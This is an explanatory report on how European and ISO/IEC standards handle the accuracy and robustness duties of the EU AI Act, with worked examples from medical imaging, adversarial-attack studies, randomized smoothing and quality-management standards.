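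Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard to support procedure and leave value judgements to providers, subject to a final decision by enforcement authorities. One of their reasons is that European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and critics dispute whether private committees should answer them at all. Another is that researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates across fields. The standard is unfinished, but their forecast is probably right. The accuracy part of the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-4, is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu, and the documents closest to it in subject don't set thresholds either.

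### What the existing standard and drafts specify

ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, is the most developed of these documents. It covers classification, which means sorting items into categories such as "melanoma" and "no melanoma". It sets out five steps: choosing the task, specifying the metrics, running the evaluation, collecting the outputs, and generating the results. It also covers metrics, statistical tests of whether two models really differ, and what to report. It warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. It has no clause on acceptance thresholds and, apart from examples in its annexes, does not deal with particular applications.

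A full international standard is to replace it. ISO registered the draft on 29 May 2026, according to ISS's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. As the title indicates, the new version also covers systems that predict numbers, group similar items or make recommendations.

The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, is the most relevant to both medical examples. CEN-CENELEC circulated it in March 2026 with 39 entries for metrics and a long clause on which metrics suit which tasks. It states that no single metric fits every task. Where one class is much larger than another, users "shall" apply balanced accuracy, a weighted metric or another established remedy, so a company following the draft couldn't rely on plain accuracy for melanoma screening. Users must also be able to reproduce every calculation in full, and software has to guard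 against cases such as division by zero. The program that always answers "no" would cause this error, because precision is calculated by dividing by the number of alarms and the program raises none.

The draft does contain thresholds of another kind. When software draws a box around a suspected tumour, for example, the tester needs a rule for whether the box is close enough to the one a radiologist drew. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the draft gives 0.5 as a typical minimum. A company that used 0.3 instead could report a higher sensitivity without changing its software, so it is important to standardise or at least report this minimum. However, it only determines what counts as finding a tumour, not how many tumours the software has to find.

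The draft refers users to the "intended deployment context and the potential consequences of error" for weighting. It also gives typical ranges of values for each task to help readers interpret a score. A typical score may be too low for detecting cancer and higher than necessary for sorting holiday photographs, but a notified body might still treat the typical range as a pass mark.

The public enquiry on prEN 18281 opened on 19 March 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry forecasts publication in March 2027. The standard may help less with legal compliance than its subject suggests, because the enquiry draft's list of contents has no Annex ZA, without which the standard could not give a presumption of conformity. The draft also relies on three documents that Portail Qualité listed as still in development in July: the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213, for accuracy, precision, recall and F1,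 and two other European drafts, for datasets and task descriptions. For robustness, it refers to prEN 18229-2, which has since become the standard on transparency.

The third document, ISO/IEC 23282, covers software that processes language. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, it gives guidance on how to "select, implement and interpret" evaluation methods. DIN's September 2026 edition lists tasks including identifying a language, translating, summarising, answering questions and writing computer code.

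Accuracy is harder to define for many of these tasks because, for example, a text can have many good summaries. Some metrics in the draft count the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text. A summary of a patient's file that leaves out the "no" before "melanoma" could still score very well on such a metric. The draft also includes metrics that compare meaning, and procedures for human ratings, which are slower and depend on the raters. The draft has requirements for test data and computing resources but no clause on acceptance thresholds. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments on the draft until 4 November, so the final text is still some way off.

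Another international project, ISO/IEC 26582, would come closer to a pass or fail decision. It would set requirements for assessing an AI system's "functional correctness", which is roughly what the Act means by accuracy. According to ETUC, it was still a proposal in February 2026, with a vote open until the end of April.

### The benchmarks in Article 15

The benchmarks the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) could fill part of the gap. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. For example, a public body might keep 2,000 photographs of moles with their biopsy results and run every company's detector on them. Notified bodies could then compare products directly, and a small company would not have to find 59 melanomas of its own.

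Very little is publicly known about this work. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks and what form they would take. The Act only requires the Commission to encourage their development and sets no deadline, so the Commission can comply even if no benchmark is ready when the duties begin.

Benchmarks would settle only some of the four choices. They fix the metric and the test data, but a benchmark built from Finnish patients could be a poor guide to how a detector performs in Spain. Researchers also use benchmarks mainly to rank models, while the question under the Act is whether one system is good enough for its purpose, and the best of ten detectors may still miss too many cancers. Benchmarks also become less informative as developers tune their models to them, so somebody would have to keep replacing the test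 photographs.

### Do some sectors already have thresholds?

Value judgements do not always prevent regulators and engineers from setting numerical limits, especially in medicine. In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications with minimum sensitivity and specificity for certain laboratory tests, including HIV tests, even though this involved value judgements about missed infections and false alarms.

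Medical device manufacturing also has numerical accuracy requirements. Zanon Diaz and colleagues examined AI that inspects the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves and stents, for defects on the production line. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically require 95% confidence that the inspection detects at least 99% of defects, which means finding every one of 299 defective items.

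However, these figures are a convention among manufacturers, and inspection is easier to test than diagnosis. Good practice is to include 25% to 50% defective items in the test, and a manufacturer short of real defects can make artificial ones, which a company testing melanoma detection can't do with melanomas. A false alarm on the production line is also much less serious than one in a clinic, where it may lead to a biopsy, so the manufacturer can set a very high detection rate without worrying as much about false alarms. Even so, Zanon Diaz and colleagues list difficulty reaching statistical significance with few defects as a foreseeable problem for AI inspection.

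HIV tests are also easier to standardise than most AI systems because they look for the same infection in every laboratory. An AI system for chest X-rays may be the only reader in one hospital and a second opinion in another. The company that makes it can't take its threshold from the rules for HIV tests or production lines. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, the company has to define its own threshold and persuade its notified body to accept it.

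The objection is stronger as an argument about what sectors could do. Bisconti and Galisai propose a clinical standard that would set minimum sensitivity and specificity for a particular use, such as deciding which patients to see first, within stated ranges of disease prevalence. Those ranges would address the difference between the melanoma clinic and the general population. The standard would also require the system's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups. A committee of radiologists, patients and manufacturers could probably agree on such a standard for lung cancer, but it would then need another for melanoma, and possibly separate ones for screening and referral.

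This approach doesn't work for hiring. A biopsy can show whether a mole was melanoma, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Nobody can therefore calculate how many good applicants the software missed, or check whether it meets a minimum sensitivity. A sector standard for hiring would first have to define a good applicant. The duties for hiring tools also begin eight months before those for medical devices.

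## Why is robustness hard to standardise?

An accuracy test gives the X-ray company its figure of 94 cancers found in every 100. A robustness test measures how far that figure falls when a hospital buys a new scanner, a technician overexposes an image or somebody tampers with a file. The company has to measure accuracy before and after the change, so all the difficulties of measuring accuracy apply here too. It also has to decide which changes to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

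### Robustness of what?

A company testing its software for robustness first has to say which measure of performance should stay stable. Suppose a new scanner produces slightly darker images, and cancer-detection software raises fewer alarms on them. It now finds 88 of every 100 cancers instead of 94, but it raises a false alarm for only 4 of every 100 healthy patients instead of 8. If 1 patient in 100 has cancer, the share of correct answers rises from 92% to 96%, even though the number of missed cancers has doubled. A company that defined robustness as a stable share of correct answers could report that its software coped well with the new scanner, but it would have to report a problem if it had chosen sensitivity, the share of cancers found.

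As with accuracy, the right measure of robustness depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, where precision must stay high and recall matters less.

### Robustness to what?

Even a single product, such as one that analyses X-rays, can face many kinds of change in its inputs. X-rays of the same patient differ because the patient moves or because image processing adds noise. Machines and patients also differ between hospitals. Researchers usually call these changes natural because they arise in ordinary use. In an adversarial change, an attacker deliberately computes a small alteration to the input that makes the model err.

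Natural and adversarial changes need different tests, because an attacker can deliberately cause failures that would rarely happen by chance. Suppose one noise pattern in a million changes a system's diagnosis from "cancer" to "no cancer". A hospital where noise occurs at random will probably never see that pattern, but an attacker will search for it. A company can test robustness to natural changes by estimating average performance from a sample, but to show adversarial robustness it has to look for the worst case or prove that no bad case exists.

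The AI Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity issue, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also applies Article 15's term "robustness" to resistance to deliberate manipulation. JTC 21 follows the Act in separating robustness from cybersecurity, so the X-ray company will need two standards for what an engineer might consider one property.

Not all systems need to be robust to the same changes. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) includes this distinction in a method for safety assurance. In its example of a track detector, developers may argue that attacks don't matter for the intended use, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the relevant field approves the argument. This is sensible engineering,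 but the list of tests then depends on who is in the team, and two notified bodies could accept different lists for very similar products.

### A definition that a tester can apply

ISO/IEC (2021), in the technical report TR 24029-1, defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can meet that literally, since no software can find a tumour in an image that is completely black. A tester needs a limit on the circumstances, and the usual mathematical definition of local robustness supplies one:

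f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x is a test image, x′ is an altered version of it, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. The model is locally robust at x if no alteration within the distance ε (epsilon) changes its output.

Somebody still has to choose ε and how to measure distance, and no single measure matches what people regard as a small change. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the same series, gives the example of a photograph of a car that the model should still recognise after a rotation of up to 5 degrees, where the distance is an angle. This rotation hardly matters to a person, but it moves nearly every pixel, so it is a very large change if distance is measured by adding up differences in pixel values.

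The definition is also local, so a result for one patient's X-ray does not apply to the next patient's. A global property would cover every possible input. ISO/IEC considers global properties feasible for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and engineers can state its valid range. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can write an equivalent rule for X-rays.

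Finally, the definition does not require the answer to be right. The melanoma program that always answers "no" is perfectly robust, because changing a photograph never changes its answer. A robustness figure is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

### What each kind of assessment can show

ISO/IEC sorts the methods in TR 24029-1 into three families. The table applies them to the X-ray software.

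| Family | Example | What a good result shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Compare sensitivity on images from the old and new scanners | Performance on the test data, with a stated level of confidence | The test data represent the change well |
| Formal | Prove that no change within a set limit alters the answer | A mathematical property of every input within the limit | Engineers can describe the limit mathematically, and the method can handle the model |
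| Empirical | Let radiologists use the software in a hospital and judge it | Acceptable behaviour in the situations they tried | The situations and the judges are a good guide |

ISO/IEC treats the three methods as complementary and acknowledges their limits. Test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. Proofs usually need approximations because images contain so many values and neural networks have so many parameters. A formal method can also end without a proof or a counterexample, in which case the company still doesn't know whether the system is robust.

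All three mainly concern changes to inputs, but Article 15 is broader. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the robustness duty with methods that also include drift detection, which monitors incoming data for gradual change, and chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a running system. An X-ray program that works with every scanner but fails without alerting anyone when a server crashes would not be robust in the Act's sense.

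### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Formal guarantees are an appealing basis for a standard because an auditor could check a proof without judging whether the test data were suitable. Randomised smoothing is one of the best-known methods for producing such guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact size of the guarantee it gives.

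The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The smoothed model's answer is the most common answer among the copies. If there are two possible answers and a noisy copy gets the more common one with probability p, then no change smaller than the radius R can alter the smoothed model's answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

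The proof is based on the worst possible model. Altering the image shifts all its noisy copies, and some may cross the boundary between the two answers. Cohen and colleagues showed that the most copies cross when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, the share of copies with the original answer falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16, where the majority can flip. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works inside, so it applies to very large networks, which most other certification methods could not handle at the time.

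The company can't calculate p exactly, but it can estimate p with the formula for testing sensitivity. If 299 noisy copies all receive the answer being tested, the company can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. A computer can make that many copies in moments.

The difficulty is that a radius of 1.16 covers little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee also covers an attacker who alters only 100 values and moves each by about 30 levels.

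Brightening the whole image by one grey level moves it a distance of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. Light fog might shift every value by 20 levels, a distance of about 30. To cover that with p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 3,300 grey levels on a scale that has only 256, and nothing of the picture would be left. Increasing p does not help much, since even p = 0.99999, which would take about 300,000 identical answers to establish, gives a radius of only 2.1.

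The software may cope well with fog or a brighter image, but the guarantee doesn't cover those changes. It is even less relevant at a different hospital, because an X-ray of a new patient on a new machine is not a slightly altered version of any image in the test set. If the software misses a tumour, the guarantee means only that it will still miss the tumour after small changes to the image.

The figures above follow from the formula, so engineers can improve them only by making models tolerate more noise or by using additional information about the model. Researchers are still working on the method, as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows. A standard could sensibly accept such a guarantee as evidence of robustness to one type of attack, but not of robustness in general.

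### Two medical systems with different tests

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images. One tested kidney cancer software against attacks, and the other tested tuberculosis software on patients from another country. Both measured AUROC, a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
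| Images | Microscope slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | A public cancer collection | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Change tested | Deliberate attacks | Images from the United States |
| AUROC before | 0.960 | 0.85 |
| AUROC after | 0.429 | 0.70 |

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained a network on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, and tested it on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They then altered the test images using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to pixel values in the direction that most increases the model's error. At three increasing attack strengths, the AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429. People could see the alterations only at more than 100 times the highest of these strengths.

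The network scored 0.960 on the Aachen slides, which came from a different source than the training slides. It therefore did well after a natural change but failed under attack, so good results in one kind of test are weak evidence of good results in the other.

The tuberculosis figures come from *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, which also cites a review of research on detecting tuberculosis from X-rays. In 80% of that research, developers tested their software on the same databases they had trained it on, or did not say which databases they tested on. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* criticises chest X-ray software on similar grounds. When the test images come from the same population as the training images, developers usually learn nothing about how their software will perform elsewhere.

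The fall from 0.85 to 0.70 is hard to interpret. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones were labelled for features associated with the disease and included other lung conditions. Some of the drop may come from the different labels rather than the patients or machines. A company with this result would not know whether to retrain its software or relabel its test set.

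Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different assessments. That is true of these studies, but context is only part of the explanation, because the researchers were also investigating different questions. Hospitals store slides and X-rays on similar networks, and both can come from unfamiliar populations, so each product plausibly needs testing against both attacks and unfamiliar patients. If a standard let companies choose their tests as freely as the researchers did, a notified body could receive one report on attacks and another on foreign patients, and have no way to tell which product was more robust.

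### Robustness can cost accuracy

Making software more robust can make it less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their smoothed model classified 67% of the photographs correctly with noise of σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius, but it also hides the fine details that distinguish one category from another, which on a chest X-ray could include a small tumour.

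The kidney software lost much less accuracy when it was made more robust. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues retrained the network on attacked images so that it would learn to ignore the alterations. Its AUROC on ordinary slides fell only from 0.960 to 0.954, while its score under the strongest of the three attacks rose from 0.429 to 0.932. For a harder task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the score on ordinary slides fell from 0.782 to 0.754. Making software robust to natural changes may not reduce accuracy at all, since training on images from more hospitals can improve both.

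So the trade-off between accuracy and robustness varies with the method and the task, and a standard for all AI systems could not specify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in robustness. Article 15 doesn't specify this either. Read literally, its phrase "as resilient as possible" would require the X-ray company to keep improving resilience even when each improvement made the software miss more cancers. A standard could at least require companies to report accuracy on unaltered data before and after any change meant to increase robustness.

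### Why passing known attacks is not enough

An ordinary accuracy test can use a random sample of patients to draw conclusions about patients outside the sample. Testing against known attacks does not allow this, because they are not a random sample of future attacks. An attacker can study the defence and design something that gets around it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack. They also note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

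In the kidney study, for example, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried six types of attack on 450 image sections after the retraining. At the highest of the three main strengths, five types succeeded in fewer than 7% of cases. The sixth, AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image instead of adding noise, succeeded in 76% of cases at its strongest setting. It had succeeded in 56% of cases against the original network, so the retraining had made the network more vulnerable to this attack.

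This is a problem for any standard that lists attacks. The third part of the ISO/IEC series gives two examples, projected gradient descent and the simpler fast gradient sign method. A company that ran only those two on the retrained network would have found that each succeeded less than 7% of the time, and could have reported that its product was robust. Companies can also train against the attacks a standard lists, as the kidney researchers did, which makes the test easier to pass without necessarily making the software safer.

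Changing the type of model doesn't solve the problem either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found vision transformers, a newer design, far more resistant to attack and recommended them for pathology. A standard requiring transformers would have seemed well founded in 2022, but by 2026 *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* described attacks that exploit the attention mechanism central to that design.

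A fixed list of attacks makes a robustness test repeatable, but developers can easily prepare for it. A better rule would require testers to adapt their attacks to each system and its defences, and to report how much effort they spent. But the results would then depend on the testers' skill, and two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same product.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

SC 42, the international AI committee, has gone furthest towards turning this research into standards, with a three-part series on the robustness of neural networks.

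| Part | Subject | Type of document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of all three families | Technical report | Published March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International standard | Published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft international standard | Vote closed by June 2026 |

Part 1 is a technical report, so it gives background and contains no requirements for a company to meet. It describes the families and a six-step workflow: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system met the goals. CEN-CENELEC adopted the text for Europe, also as a technical report, under the title *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023).

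Part 2 does contain requirements. A company that claims stability, for instance, must state the range of inputs and outputs for which it checked the claim, and it cannot present a test on a set of examples alone, such as 500 images, as proof. However, the standard does not specify how large the range should be, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be difficult to apply to large systems. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues noted that Europe had not adopted Part 2, although SC 42 had developed it in collaboration with JTC 21.

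Part 3 would be the most useful to the X-ray company. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in December 2025 distinguishes unusual conditions within the system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For speech recognition built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The X-ray company could make a similar distinction by listing the scanners that its software supports. If it lists only three models, poor results on a fourth don't count against the software's robustness within the domain. This gives the company a reason to keep the list short, although a shorter list also means fewer hospitals to sell to.

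The company would then test each change separately where possible, along with "meaningful combinations". Ten kinds of change make 45 pairs, and the draft leaves the company to decide which are meaningful. Robustness can also come from people. If the software reliably recognises images from an unfamiliar scanner and passes them to a radiologist, the company can count that as robust and test how well the recognition works.

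For changes such as a new scanner, the main test is how far performance drops. The company sets and justifies a maximum drop in advance, and the system counts as robust if the measured drop is smaller. The draft gives no figures, for the same reasons that make accuracy thresholds hard to set. The test can also pass a poor system and fail a better one. If the maximum is three percentage points, a detector whose sensitivity falls from 60% to 58% passes, while one that falls from 94% to 89% fails, even though the second still finds 31 more cancers in every 100. A European standard that borrowed this test would need a separate minimum for performance after the change.

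The draft is stricter about data. If a company compares two datasets, they must differ mainly in the change it wants to test. The tuberculosis comparison would probably not qualify, because the countries, machines, patients and labels all differed. To meet the rule, a company might have to X-ray the same patients on two machines, which is expensive and exposes them to extra radiation. Simulating the second machine is cheaper, but someone has to show that the simulation is realistic.

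Tamponi and colleagues called Part 3 promising before this draft appeared, and expected it to cover both attacks and changes in the data. The draft, which ISO/IEC lists at 16 pages, covers changes in the data fairly thoroughly, but its section on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long.

As Tamponi and colleagues read it, the Commission's request to the European committees calls for standards that offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them for a given purpose. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre also calls for a small number of general requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible and would leave the detail to standards for particular fields. They are probably right about thresholds, but a catalogue of common changes for each type of data, with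 a suitable test for each change, looks more achievable. Part 3 has scattered examples that could be a start, such as lighting for photographs and interference from power lines for heart recordings.

### Language models and systems without neural networks

The definition of local robustness suits images better than text. Deleting "no" from "no sign of a tumour" in a medical report reverses the meaning, so the software's answer should change, whereas paraphrasing the whole report changes almost every word but should leave the answer the same. Researchers have calculated how many word substitutions a text classifier can withstand, but the number of words changed does not measure how much the meaning has changed.

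ISO/IEC offers a more practical approach in Part 3. The tester makes an edit with a predictable effect and checks for that effect. Swapping two neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a message should not change a classifier's answer. Adding a cheerful phrase to a review should not greatly reduce the software's confidence that the review is positive. These tests don't need correct answers for comparison, so a company can run thousands of them cheaply, but they find only problems that somebody thought to test for. Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, a subtler method for medical question answering that adds misleading details about the patient to see whether the model changes its answer.

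Models that generate text are harder still to test because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a hiring tool built on a language model scores a CV 7 out of 10 on one run and 6 on the next. If the score falls by one point after the tester adds a typo, the typo may not be the cause. The company first has to measure the ordinary variation by running each CV many times. It could instead fix the random settings so that the output repeats, but that often fails to reproduce how the tool behaves in use. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require stable measured properties instead of identical outputs. For the hiring tool, the average score and its spread would have to stay within limits that somebody would again have to set.

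All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 apply only to neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues include generative and general-purpose models among the systems that the series largely leaves out. Most of these are neural networks, so they formally fall within its scope, even if the methods suit them poorly. Decision trees are a clearer gap because they aren't neural networks, and lenders use them to score credit, a high-risk use under Annex III. The performance-drop test needs only inputs and outputs, so it would work on a decision tree with hardly any changes. But the provider would be using a test from a standard that doesn't cover its product, and under internal control no outside body would check before sale whether the provider had applied it properly.

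## Why can Europe not simply adopt the international standards?

SC 42, the international AI committee, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had another 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité. JTC 21, its European counterpart, had published 18. A lack of documents therefore does not explain why the AI Act's standards are late.

Europe adopts many of the international standards. ETUC lists European editions of SC 42's standards on terminology, machine-learning systems, quality models and risk management, among others. But adoption alone brings no presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 itself wrote EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited. For example, JTC 21 has adopted the international risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, but is still drafting a separate one, prEN 18228, for the Act.

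According to seminar slides published by Standards Norway, the official "international first" principle means that European committees should build on ISO and IEC work as far as possible, provided that it shares the Act's objectives and approach and covers the same types of risk. The European Commission repeated this condition in its 2025 request for standards and added that definitions and obligations must be consistent too.

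Other international standards have met similar conditions. The X-ray company probably already uses ISO 13485 for quality management and ISO 14971 for risk management, and the Commission has cited European editions of both under medical device law. Both are meant to keep products safe, while most of SC 42's best-known standards are about how an organisation manages its AI.

### Risks to people and risks to the organisation

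The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, contrasts two meanings of "risk". In the Act, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In corporate risk management, it commonly means the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an expected result.

Suppose the X-ray software misses 6 of every 100 cancers. The Act's definition requires the company to consider how many patients this harms and how badly, while the corporate definition would let it concentrate on lawsuits and lost sales. Buying liability insurance would then reduce the company's own risk without changing the patients' risk.

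According to the Commission's slides, the Act's definition of risk matches the one in Guide 51, ISO and IEC's own guide to writing safety standards, so this is not really a disagreement between Europe and the rest of the world.

At the same webinar, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), presented its analysis of ISO/IEC 23894 and of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It found four problems:

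- Their objectives and terms, including "risk", differ from the Act's.
- They concentrate on the organisation and have little to do with the product.
- They consist largely of guidance, with few requirements.
- They leave technical gaps in several areas that the Act covers.

The JRC had been making such comparisons since the Commission proposed the Act. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) set out to map existing standards onto the proposal. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European work would address many of the remaining gaps.

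*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, says that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. It adds that existing international standards omit many modern systems, including those that use generative AI. But it also warns that a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

The JRC is part of the Commission, which will review the standards, so it is not a neutral judge. One of the people who wrote the brief had presented the Act on the Commission's behalf at the webinar. The brief is probably a good guide to what the Commission will accept, although it does not state an official position.

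### What the request says about accuracy

The request calls for standards that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must select, declare, reliably measure and validate metrics and levels, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC wants general rules that make providers show why their choices are suitable, rather than expecting a standard to list metrics and thresholds for every system.

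The vocabulary also differs. The request uses "accuracy" in the Act's broad sense and warns against confusing it with "statistical accuracy". ISO/IEC TS 4213, the international specification on classification, uses the word in the narrower sense of the share of correct answers. A European standard could borrow the formula, but it would have to explain the difference.

JTC 21 also could not just refer to the international text. Under the standardisation request, it cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard. Drafters should also avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. So JTC 21 can take the formula for sensitivity from ISO/IEC TS 4213, but it has to write the requirement to choose, measure and justify that metric itself.

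A dashboard that JTC 21 published through ETUC in September 2024, together with later lists, shows how the committee has used the main international documents.

| International document | What it offers | What JTC 21 did |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terminology | Adopted it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | Adopted it, but is drafting prEN 18228 for the Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation's management system | Wrote EN 18286 for the Act |
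| ISO/IEC 12792 | A taxonomy of information about AI systems | Developed it jointly, and is drafting prEN 18229-2 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Specifications for logging | Is developing it jointly, and is drafting prEN 18229-1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Metrics and test procedures for classification | Planned to refer to it without adopting it |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | An overview of robustness tests | Adopted it, but needed a further document for the Act |

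### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, it can be used to certify an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that carry out the certification audits.

Suppose the X-ray company applies for a certificate. The auditor first checks which of the company's activities the management system covers. Senior managers must have adopted an AI policy and shown leadership. Freshfields, a law firm, says the AI Act has no equivalent to either duty. The auditor then checks whether staff are competent, whether the company has assessed its risks and its software's effects on people, and whether it has set objectives, audited itself and corrected what went wrong. For evidence, the auditor uses documents, interviews and a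 sample of records.

The audit also covers testing. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures an organisation can use to manage its AI, and one of them calls for documented ways of verifying and validating a system. The company might show a procedure for testing each release on 500 X-rays and having a product manager sign off the results. If the records show that staff followed it for the last three releases, the auditor would have little reason to object.

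But suppose all 500 X-rays came from healthy people. The test would measure false alarms but not the share of cancers the software finds, known as its sensitivity. A good auditor might ask about this, but the standard has no rule on how many cancers a test set must contain and sets no minimum sensitivity. The company could be certified without anyone knowing its software's sensitivity. The certificate would also remain valid if the company released a new version the day after the audit, because it covers the management system and not a particular version of the product.

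The certificate still has some value as evidence that a company makes somebody responsible for testing, keeps records of its tests and deals with the faults it finds. Such a company is more likely to know how accurate its software is. The JRC also thought that a European quality-management standard could reuse some of the clauses.

ISO/IEC 42001 will not provide a presumption of conformity under the Act, but a home-grown European standard will, according to Danish Standards' *Questions from the webinar*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

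### How EN 18286 differs

The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which the Greek standards body ELOT put online, shows what JTC 21 changed. The published text may differ in places, since JTC 21 revised the draft after the enquiry.

The first change is to the purpose of the system. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set objectives that suit its own aims, whereas the draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Adam Leon Smith, who was the draft's project editor, remarks in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this definition surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems. Clause 4.4 requires the provider to write a strategy for complying with each essential requirement, including accuracy and robustness. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 but shows no counterpart for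 clause 4.4.

Providers also have less choice under a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation omit a control if it justifies doing so, but Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not allow a provider to select from a list. Clause 8.3.2 of the draft obliges the provider to set accuracy and robustness requirements for each system, and these must be unambiguous and verifiable. A provider could specify "a sensitivity of at least 90% on these three scanners" but not "high accuracy". The requirements must also not conflict, so the X-ray company would have to decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for robustness.

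Clause 8.4.1 requires the company's plan to contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting test results, and to describe the test conditions well enough for somebody to repeat the test. A company that set a limit for sensitivity could not meet it by testing 500 healthy patients. Where no cited standard or common specification covers an essential requirement, clause 4.4.3 also requires the company to justify its chosen method and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Since no accuracy standard has been cited, every provider that follows the text would now have to do this for accuracy.

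None of these clauses determines whether the limit should be 90% or 70%. The draft's Annex ZA links its clauses to the Act's articles on quality management and post-market monitoring, and to part of the article on technical documentation, but not to Article 15. A company that follows EN 18286 should therefore know how accurate its software is, but it gets no presumption that this level is appropriate.

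### The decision against joint development

In September 2024, ETUC reported in a newsletter that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. The only explanation ETUC gave was "the specificities of the European context". The decision directly affected work on accuracy and robustness, which were then part of the trustworthiness framework.

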